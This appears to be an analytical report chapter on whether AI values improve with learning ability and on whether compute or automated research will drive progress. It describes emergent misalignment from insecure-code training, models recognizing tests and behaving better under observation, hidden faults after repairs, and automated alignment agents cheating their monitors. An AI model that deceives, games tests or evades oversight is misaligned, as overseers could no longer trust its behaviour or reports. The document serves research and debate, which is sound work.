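
### Sutskever's suggestion

Ilya Sutskever hopes that one discovery might help machines both learn better and acquire good values. In his 2025 interview with Patel, he said that alignment is difficult because a machine's ability to learn human values is fragile, and so is its ability to optimize them once learned. He asked whether both are "instances of unreliable generalization". If they are, whatever lets people learn a trade from little practice might also let a machine learn honesty from a few examples and stay honest in an unfamiliar situation. He said that nobody can answer this question yet.

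In the CoinRun experiment, the agent's skill generalized to new levels but its goal did not, so good values may not come with better learning. The idea that they do is attractive because it would explain several failures at once. For example, a model that is honest in conversation but not in its reports on long tasks looks like a student who can solve only textbook problems.

It helps to treat the two as separate chances. Let p be the chance that training instils the right goal, and g the chance that whatever the machine has learned still works in a new situation. Then

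right goal, pursued competently = p × g

wrong goal, pursued competently = (1 − p) × g

and in the remaining cases the machine simply fails. These are the results for some invented values:

| | Right goal, competent | Wrong goal, competent | Simple failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.9, g = 0.5 | 45 percent | 5 percent | 50 percent |
| p = 0.9, g = 0.95 | 85.5 percent | 9.5 percent | 5 percent |
| p = 0.99, g = 0.95 | 94 percent | 1 percent | 5 percent |

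From the first row to the second, better generalization makes the machine far more useful but also nearly doubles the chance that it competently pursues the wrong goal. In the third row, better learning also raises p, which is what Sutskever hopes for, so the dispute is about whether p rises with g.

Sutskever's main evidence that good values can come with better learning is people. He thinks their sense of how well things are going is very robust, with a few exceptions such as addiction. Almost everyone cares about their standing with others, including people with serious mental or emotional difficulties. But he believes this concern is inborn, and he finds it mysterious how evolution produced it. Evolution could make people like a smell by connecting certain nerves, but no nerve detects social standing, and the brain must do a lot of work to recognize it. Sutskever once wondered whether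 genes single out a fixed place in the brain where such things are represented. He rejected the idea because children who lose half of their brain still develop all the usual regions in the remaining half.

Patel suggested that this is a case of successful alignment, in which an old part of the brain supplies a crude directive, such as to seek a successful mate, and the cortex works out what success means in the modern world. If that is right, good learning keeps a goal up to date, but the goal has to come from somewhere else. Better generalization would then solve only part of the problem, because somebody would still have to figure out what to put in the reward function that Byrnes worries about.

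Sutskever doesn't rely on generalization alone either. He would like the first very powerful systems to care about sentient life. He would also like some limit on their power, because he thinks people might not like the results if such a system single-mindedly pursued even a sensible goal.

### A lesson about code that changed everything else

The best experimental evidence on how values generalize was found by accident. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, about 20 percent of the time on a selected set of questions. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

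*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes the most informative control, which used nearly the same flawed code but presented it as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the flaws themselves could not have caused it, and the difference lay in the intention behind them.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI by training models on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They asked each model 44 questions and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malice towards people or promoted something illegal or unethical. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Models trained on correct advice did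 not give answers like these. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurd advice.

RL had the same effect. Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for inaccurate answers, and it became more misaligned as training went on. A reward is a number and carries much less information than a written answer, so the model could hardly have learned a whole malicious character from rewards. They concluded that it probably already had a representation of one.

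To find it, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates the activity inside a model into features. From 2.1 million features, they picked the thousand whose activity had risen most after the bad training, then strengthened or weakened each one to see how the model's behavior changed. Ten features had the greatest control over misalignment. The strongest represented a "toxic persona", and strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned. The phrase "bad boy persona" also appeared in the written reasoning of some of the reasoning models.

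*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a similar experiment on a small set of directions in the model's internal activity, which four unrelated subjects shared before any bad training took place:

| What the researchers did | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Bad training, with no other change | 27.7 percent |
| Bad training, with the directions removed from the model's activity | 0.0 percent |
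| Bad training, with the directions removed from the weight updates | 26.6 percent |
| No bad training, with the directions added to the model's activity | up to 45.4 percent |

So knowledge from pre-training can turn into behaviour after very little further training. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the source of this knowledge among a million web documents. The documents most closely connected with the harmful features were stories about villains and domination. Training on those stories did not reliably make a model misaligned, but training on questions and answers with the same content did.

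This shows fairly directly that knowing is different from caring. A model gains information about villains by reading about them, but practice in answering as a villain changes how it behaves.

Emergent misalignment complicates Sutskever's suggestion, because the models generalized too much from narrow training on bad code. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites a possible reason from Soligo and colleagues, who argue that the broad solution is easier to find in training than a narrow one that applies only to code. A better learner might avoid the error by noticing that bad code is weak evidence about everything else, or it might draw the same broad conclusion from fewer examples.

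But the effect also gives some reason for optimism, because if a little training can make a model bad in general, it might also make one good. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code, and the examples did not have to be about ethics. They also found that models trained on natural human writing became broadly misaligned only if they had also become slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned to begin with. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not become broadly malicious, but they did become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, which are the faults that would matter most to a company whose agents work without close supervision.

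### Repairs that hide the fault

A model that passes its tests after an attempt to fix misalignment may still be misaligned. *Knowingly Wrong* describes experiments by Dubiński and colleagues in 2026, who tried three remedies for emergent misalignment. They mixed the bad examples with good ones, trained on harmless examples afterwards, or used training prompts that explicitly asked for the bad behaviour, so that the model would not treat it as normal. With all three, the misalignment disappeared from general tests but came back when a prompt resembled the original training.

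If a model still misbehaves, but only on prompts that look like insecure coding tasks, a tester who asks what it would do as ruler of the world will find nothing wrong. The 200 harmless examples may therefore have corrected the model less than they appeared to.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, met a related difficulty in September 2025 when they tried to train models not to scheme. A model schemes if it pretends to cooperate while secretly pursuing another goal. They measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They gave OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini a short set of principles against such behaviour and trained them to reason about the principles before acting. Then they tested the models in 26 kinds of situation unlike the training:

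| Model | Covert actions before | Covert actions after |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13 percent | 0.4 percent |
| o4-mini | 8.7 percent | 0.3 percent |

The training carried over to new situations. But the models' written reasoning also showed more awareness that someone might be testing them, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore appear only in tests.

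Suppose, with an invented figure, that the trained o3 recognized 80 percent of its tests and behaved perfectly in all of those. All its covert actions then came from the other 20 percent, where the rate must have been

0.4 / 0.2 = 2 percent

That is five times the measured rate. It would still be a large improvement, because the untrained model's rate when it was unaware of a test was probably at least 13 percent. The training would have reduced covert actions by a factor of 6.5 or more, rather than the measured 32. But the correction grows quickly as the share of tests the model recognizes rises. If it recognized 98 percent of them, the same calculation would give a rate of 20 percent in the rest, and the training might only have taught the model to recognize tests.

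Better learning could make matters worse here, because a model that generalizes well from few clues will be good at recognizing when it is being tested.

### Letting models do the alignment research

If good values don't come automatically, people can train them in separately, and AI models may now be able to do much of that work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten faults, including deception, flattery, reward hacking and power-seeking, in small open models with about 2 to 7 billion weights.

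For each fault, the procedure ran roughly as follows:

1. Four agents surveyed the existing research.
2. Five others worked in parallel. Each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A separate model read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the faulty model for about half an hour on one chip.
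5. A program scored the result on three to five tests, and the agents shared what they had learned and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.94 has closed 85 percent of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the tests with a geometric mean, which punishes a method that neglects one of them. If a method closes 90 percent of the gap on two tests and 10 percent on a third, the ordinary average is 63 percent, but the geometric mean is

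(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1)^(1/3) ≈ 43 percent

The agents reduced all ten faults without much loss of general ability. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In most cases they worked in Petri too, which stages longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Agents that worked on only one test did not find methods that generalized. In this respect alignment resembles other skills, which also generalize better with broader practice.

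For comparison, 28 safety researchers each worked for up to eight hours and contributed ideas on seven of the faults. The agents found a method that beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. For deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the researchers closed 20 percent, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while each researcher received $150.

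The comparison favors the agents because the people had one attempt and could not see its result, while each of the agents' results is the best of about 150. If all 150 methods were equally good and chance moved their scores by a standard deviation of 3 points (an invented figure), the best one would score about 8 points above its true level. That is much too little to explain a 65-point difference, so most of the agents' advantage probably came from being able to try again.

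Monitors caught cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs, or about 38. Some agents resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. Others built training data to imitate the test, or concealed a step that broke the rules. Chen and colleagues excluded these runs, but the remaining runs may still include cheating that the monitors missed.

Somebody had also already written good tests for all ten faults, which may not be true of the most dangerous ones. Anthropic's own copy of the study omits the words "well-characterized" from its title, which is the bolder *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Chen and colleagues contrast these faults with problems that are hard to supervise, such as finding out what a model knows but does not report. On such problems, a mistaken or dishonest agent could convince people it had succeeded.

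In one of their smaller experiments, they had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model than the ten small ones. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version's scores on the ten faults approached those of the version Anthropic released. Published training recipes for open models use a hundred to a thousand times as much data at this stage. Capability alone had not made Opus 4.8 well behaved, but the additional training took surprisingly little data, at least for faults that people know how to measure.

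### What developers conclude about their own models

Anthropic's ratings of its newest models do not suggest that alignment improves automatically with ability. The company rated the alignment risk of Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as "very low". In September, it rated the more capable Claude Opus 5.5 one step worse, as "low".

A worse rating need not mean worse values. The risk depends on how often a model would try to do something harmful, how much harm it could do, and how likely the safeguards are to stop it. If a new model tries half as often but could do four times as much harm, and the safeguards stay the same, the risk is

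0.5 × 4 = 2 times as high

Anthropic could therefore have improved the model's behaviour and still had to raise its risk rating. This should not reassure anyone who hopes that alignment will keep pace with ability without extra effort, because behaviour would have to improve as fast as the possible harm increases just to keep the risk constant.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is similar evidence, since that model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. In both cases the company reported something unfavourable about its own product. Such statements deserve more weight than praise, for the same reason Minsky's warnings about expert systems did.

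A favourable assessment is worth less, and not only because the company has an interest in it. Tests can rule out common faults but not rare ones. If a tester runs n independent trials and sees no failure, she can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is below

3 / n

A model that doesn't fail in 10,000 trials could still have a failure rate as high as 0.03 percent. If it carried out 10 million tasks a day, it could fail up to 3,000 times daily. This estimate assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the model behaves the same in both. The anti-scheming experiment gives reason to doubt the second assumption.

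Companies can see the training data, the model's internal activity and the records of millions of real tasks, which outsiders can't. Their assessments are therefore the best evidence about known faults in ordinary use, but weak evidence about how a model would behave if it had a real opportunity to do serious harm and believed nobody was watching.

### The case for optimism, and whether success will last

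Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI before he moved to Anthropic, is among those who think alignment research is going well enough to hand much of it to machines. He co-wrote *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* with Wen, Qiu and colleagues. It describes AI agents working on the open problem of how to train a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it. The weaker model stands in for people, who will have to supervise machines smarter than they are. The agents did better than human researchers, and Wen and colleagues conclude that automating this kind of research is already practical. They think the bottleneck in alignment is now the number of human researchers, because there are far more promising ideas than people to try them.

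On this view, people need only align a model well enough for it to help align the next one, rather than align a superintelligence directly. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* credits this milestone to Leike's influence. The talk also argues that such help may be necessary, because people may be too slow and too few to do the work themselves if alignment turns out to need a lot of it in a short time.

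This is a strong argument, and the experiments on small models support it. Current models respond well to alignment training and already contain the ideas it needs, and trying to correct them takes fewer resources than it used to. At least some repairs have also worked outside their own tests.

The usual reply is that stronger models may differ from these in important ways. If a researcher fails to correct deception in a model with 2 billion weights, she can try again, and the model probably can't tell what she is looking for. A stronger model might recognize her tests, and a failed correction might let it cause lasting damage. *Can we safely automate alignment research* adds that a model doing alignment research might itself be scheming. It could then do excellent work on faults with reliable tests while steering people away from the faults that affect its own goals. Stronger models may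 also get more of their ability from RL, which Byrnes expects to make them more deceptive.

A machine might be safe without caring about exactly what people care about. According to *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, its motives can be quite unlike a person's as long as they lead to safe behaviour in every dangerous situation it actually meets. For example, a machine that refuses to deceive anyone could be safe without any wider love of humanity. But it might still look for the nearest alternative that its rules don't forbid, such as a misleading silence. Its developers would also have to know that it would keep refusing in situations they have never been able to test.

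Pessimists should also say what would change their minds, because if no success on a present model counts, nothing could show them to be wrong until it is too late. A reasonable measure is how much alignment training successive models need to reach the same standard on tests they don't recognize as tests. If the amount falls as models improve, Sutskever's link between good learning and good values is probably real. If it rises, or if testers can no longer write such tests, developers are relying on alignment training whose results they can't check.

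## Whether resources or automated research will close the gap

Developers can try to get from present systems to general AI by scaling up the methods that have worked so far, or by using AI systems to look for what is missing. The first approach needs growing supplies of money, chips, electricity and data. The second depends on how much of AI research AI systems can do. It also needs chips, because both human and AI researchers have to test their ideas.

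### How long the resources can grow

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) put the growth of training compute at 4 to 5 times a year since 2010. The world's stock of AI chips, measured by what it can compute, grows only about 3.3 times a year. A laboratory whose chips grow at that slower rate can keep its largest training run on the faster trend only by giving the run a larger share of them. OpenAI's final training runs took about 10 percent of its research computing in 2024, and experiments took the rest. At 4.5 against 3.3 times a year, the final runs would use up everything after

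log(10) / log(4.5/3.3) ≈ 7.4 years

The squeeze would come well before that, since a laboratory with no chips for experiments can't improve its methods.

Money is a nearer limit. Genewein and colleagues split the growth of effective computing power into three yearly factors: about 1.5 from cheaper hardware, 2.5 from higher spending and 3 from better methods. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft expect about $760 billion of capital spending in 2026, though not all of it is for AI. If that sum grew 2.5 times a year, by 2029 it would reach

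760 × 2.5³ ≈ 11,900 billion dollars

or roughly 40 percent of what the American economy now produces in a year. Growth has in fact already fallen below this rate. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that the four companies' plans, then about $725 billion, were 77 percent above the year before. Revenue may pay for some of the increase. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's had grown about tenfold a year, to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025, but he added that such a curve can't go on forever because "the GDP is only so large".

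Epoch AI's list from September 2026 puts the largest AI data centre in operation, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts. If each year its successors needed 4.5 times as much computing power and chips did 1.5 times as much work per unit of electricity (an invented figure), the power demand would triple annually and reach 230 gigawatts after five years, nearly half of average American electricity consumption. Local opposition makes building harder. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026. Memory is also in short supply. SK Hynix, a leading maker of the fast memory that AI chips use, said in October 2025 that it had already sold all its 2026 output.

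The best-known public estimate of which input will run short first is already two years old. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI expected electricity to be the tightest limit, followed by chip production and then data, but still thought a training run about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would be possible by 2030.

Data could become the limit sooner than that order suggests, depending on what kind developers need. Epoch AI also estimated in 2024 that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, eight times what Alibaba used for Qwen3. If developers enlarge the model and its data together, using eight times the text takes 64 times the computing power, and computing power grows that much in less than three years. After that, they would have to reuse text or generate their own. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains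 where generating text works. A model can write many mathematics problems and solutions, and developers can train its successor on the solutions that check out. In fields where answers are hard to check, the model's mistakes also go into the training data.

Genewein and colleagues think effective computing power might keep growing at its recent pace without major obstacles until the end of the decade, when it would reach about a thousand times today's level. If known methods need that much to produce general AI, a shortage of computing power will probably not prevent it, but if they need a millionfold increase, better methods would have to provide most of that increase.

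### What AI systems do in AI research now

Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the figure. OpenAI claimed the same month to have reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the research priorities at OpenAI.

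The companies' spending supports these claims better than the labels do. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's use of coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. Over 250 working days that would be $150,000, as much as many engineers earn. Spending that much suggests that the agents are useful, although OpenAI is paying itself for its own models, and heavy use doesn't prove that the research got better.

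In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested the quality of automated research by giving agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly. Two papers are a small sample, and stronger models have appeared since, but the judges knew each problem unusually well.

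METR compared agents with people on a cheaper and more exact task, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements had made the training 33 times faster, and that a person needs roughly 16 hours for each further 1 percent improvement. Most of those hours go into ideas that fail. METR started six models from an already highly optimized version and let each spend up to $10,000, but the models made only small contributions.

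Cunningham and Shetty (2026) explain such results in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* by comparing an agent to a robot that picks the apples it can reach. The robot may clear a neglected tree very quickly, but we can't infer much from that about how it would do on a tree that good pickers have already picked. An agent's early successes are therefore a poor guide to its later ones.

There is also some evidence that models are acquiring judgement. Anthropic compared the decisions of its researchers and its models at points in real research projects. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude models from 2025 made better decisions than the researchers half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026. However, choosing the next step in someone else's project is easier than choosing the project. In a statement in ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish gives METR's more recent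 conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

### Ten times the researchers with the same chips

Even perfect automated researchers might not speed up research much. Mukunda writes in The Korea Times that Los Alamos, where the Manhattan Project's physicists worked, accounted for just 4 percent of the project's cost, while 80 percent went to the plants that made uranium and plutonium. A second Los Alamos would not have produced a bomb much sooner without more plants.

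Economists describe this with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. For two equally important inputs, a common one is

Y = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is research output, L is research labour, human or automated, and K is the computing power available for experiments. All three start at 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. Now multiply the labour by ten and leave the chips alone. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and

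Y = 1 / (0.5/10 + 0.5) ≈ 1.8

If σ is 2, then ρ is 0.5 and

Y = (0.5 × √10 + 0.5)² ≈ 4.3

The difference grows with the number of researchers:

| Research labour | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 4.3 times |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 times | 266 times |

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute (σ) is 0.5, a laboratory could add any number of AI researchers and never more than double its output, because they would spend their time waiting for chips.

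Nobody knows which column is right. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from how laboratories mixed researchers and computing as relative prices changed. The two inputs replace each other easily in one specification but hardly at all in the other, which accounts for the growing size of the best models. A fixed stock of chips supports the same number of experiments each year if tests on small models are good enough, but fewer each year if a test has to be nearly as large as the model it is meant to improve.

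The transformer's history is compatible with both views. Its inventors needed few chips, but most of its advantage appears only at large scale, so an automated researcher with few chips could have invented it without noticing how good it was.

The code that AI now writes makes a useful example. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. METR (2026) calculated what this would mean for a researcher who used to spend half her time coding. If coding and her other work count equally and neither easily replaces the other, her output rises by

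8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times

The gain in labour would be a factor of 2.3 to 2.7 if AI mostly speeds up the less important code, and smaller still if the new code is just wordier. If merging eight times as much code amounts to 2.8 times the labour, and the chips are fixed, the laboratory's research output rises by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 under the formula above.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could settle the matter by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing what they achieve. Since this experiment is expensive, the company could start by asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

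### When progress would feed itself

People use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI to AI research, from a chatbot that helps a programmer to a machine that designs its successor alone. Cunningham and colleagues ask more narrowly about "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning progress that would keep accelerating even if nobody added people or chips. Fully automating AI research does not guarantee this, because each new idea may be harder to find than the last.

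Their estimate has three steps, with ability measured in points on Epoch's index:

1. A model that is one point better raises a laboratory's research effort by some percentage, e.
2. More research effort makes methods more efficient by about the same percentage in the long run. The evidence is that both have roughly tripled each year.
3. Each 1 percent of added efficiency is worth about 0.065 points.

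One point therefore leads to 6.5 × e further points. If e is above about 15 percent, each point produces more than one other, and progress accelerates by itself. For comparison, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread this over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose benefit was doubtful, and Claude Opus 4.8. That comes to about 9 percent a point, and the strength of the loop is

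6.5 × ln(4)/16 ≈ 0.56

This estimate is probably too high, because people overestimate how much AI helps them and because labour is only part of what research needs. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026), the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam separately estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its present strength between 0.1 and 0.2. The calculation above gives a closer result, 0.14 to 0.28, if AI makes people 1.4 to 2 times as productive, as technical workers told METR in a survey.

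A loop can also speed progress up a great deal without sustaining itself. If each point leads to s further points, the total is

1 + s + s² + … = 1 / (1 − s)

so in this simple model a loop of 0.5 eventually doubles the pace that outside inputs alone would produce. Naam's figures give a speedup of 1.1 to 1.25 times. This is close to the 1.15 to 1.3 times that Ryan Greenblatt had expected for this year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz.

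METR's November report on Anthropic is hard to reconcile with such a weak loop. METR estimated that the pace of progress had nearly doubled, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's guess that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. If AI caused the whole speedup, the plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times would correspond to loop strengths of 0.23 to 0.67, all below 1. But the formula describes a loop that has had time to take full effect, and Anthropic's has not. The loop may therefore be stronger than the speedup so far implies, and Cunningham and colleagues expect it to strengthen as models improve.

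The productivity estimates that Anthropic's employees gave METR should carry little weight here. In October, they told METR that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. The estimates came from informal polls, and METR considered them very weak evidence. METR saw no major obstacle in methods, chips or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about such obstacles several times during the review and said it was not confident.

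*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the self-improvement loop with a reproduction number, like the one used for a disease. According to the paper, a system can pass the threshold before any acceleration is visible, and rapid progress can happen without passing it. A graph of test scores alone therefore can't show whether a laboratory has passed the threshold.

Nor would passing it lead straight to unlimited intelligence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* stresses generation time, the time that one trip around the loop takes. If the first generation took 12 months and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into

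12 + 6 + 3 + … = 24 months

If training and testing a new model always took at least a month, only five generations would fit into that time, and after that there would be one a month. Even that pace might be much too fast for anyone's comfort.

### Whether more agents find better ideas

The rest of the autumn's debate was mainly about step 2, whether more research effort brings proportionally better methods. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress had sped up but that each unit of progress had taken more resources than the last. They concluded that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find, according to the economist Noah Smith's Noahpinion post *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* Older industries show the same pattern. Mukunda cites research by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the density of computer chips takes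 more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

Patel replied that AI research is surprisingly similar to the mathematics that models have recently done well. In both, researchers can find many easy gains by persisting and connecting distant fields, and they can check the results. He estimates that an automated researcher working ten times as fast as a person, with no nights or weekends off, would do about 50 times as much work each week. He also expects automated engineers to build tens of thousands of times as many practice environments as companies have now.

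In a second post, Naam examined how much such numbers would help. Published models assume a lot. One has twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers, and another, by Alan Chan and colleagues, has twice the research labour improve software 2.6 times as fast. Naam thinks the experiments with teams of agents show something quite different. Extra agents get through many separate problems faster, but their gains on harder problems shrink quickly and may stop. He also points out that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens per researcher and ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If that relation held, the exponent would be

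log(1.6) / log(124) ≈ 0.1

and doubling the number of experiments would take about a thousand times as many tokens.

This does not prove that the agents were of little use, because they may have designed better experiments, or OpenAI may have lacked the chips to run more. The second possibility corresponds to the σ = 0.5 column of the table, and it would be a reason to buy more chips rather than give up on automated research. Naam admits that the data are limited and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

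In September, 22 researchers said that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, according to Exame. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028. Such extrapolations start from the length of tasks that models can complete, which METR can no longer measure reliably above 16 hours. Also, a long research project is not necessarily original.

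Patel's comparison with mathematics is most convincing for improvements that a researcher can test in an afternoon, such as faster training code. It is weaker for what he thinks is missing. To find out whether a new method lets a model learn a job over six months, researchers have to wait six months, however fast they think, or find a shorter test that predicts the result. Cunningham and colleagues similarly think that, in the near term, research is more likely to accelerate narrowly, in mathematics, programming and other tasks that are easy to check, than broadly. But they add that a system built only to raise test scores might come across a highly sample-efficient way of learning that also updates the model's weights during use. In that case, more resources would have produced the missing piece without anyone having to understand it first.

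### Whether alignment would keep up

Automated researchers could also work on alignment, and their success in correcting known faults in small models is a reason to expect them to help. OpenAI says its planned automated researcher should advance alignment as well as deep learning. But Smith thinks that in a sudden explosion, alignment research would immediately fall behind, and a superintelligent AI would then decide on its own alignment.

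Progress does not have to be explosive for this to be a problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that capability and alignment each need ten more years of work at the present pace, and that AI does the easily checked part of both ten times faster. If 90 percent of the capability work is easy to check, it takes

9/10 + 1 = 1.9 years

If only half of the alignment work is, that takes

5/10 + 5 = 5.5 years

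Without automation, the capable system and the knowledge of how to make it safe would have been ready at the same time. Automation nearly halves the time that alignment needs, but the capable system now arrives 3.6 years before anyone knows how to make it safe.

However, alignment experiments can need far fewer chips than capability experiments. Chen and colleagues' agents needed about half an hour on a single chip to try out a method for correcting a fault, while testing a better way to train the largest models may need thousands of chips. If experiments are what hold automated researchers back, automation could help alignment research on small models more than it helps capability research. How much this helps depends on whether the corrections also work on large models, which is doubtful.

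Companies have not yet made a convincing public case that they can manage the risk. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that full self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control, and that it would become much more important to secure, monitor and shape such systems. In February, the company had argued that its models at the time were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that argument with access to some unpublished material and did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported it.

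Smith's argument also depends on how strong the feedback is. If the loop sustains itself, he may be right that slowing progress by half gains only a few years. Two of the METR researchers who worked on the Cunningham paper wrote in a METR note (2026) that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. But as long as the loop's strength stays below 1, continued progress requires people to keep adding chips, electricity and money. They could then hold back the largest training runs and still let automated researchers work on alignment, which can start with far fewer chips.
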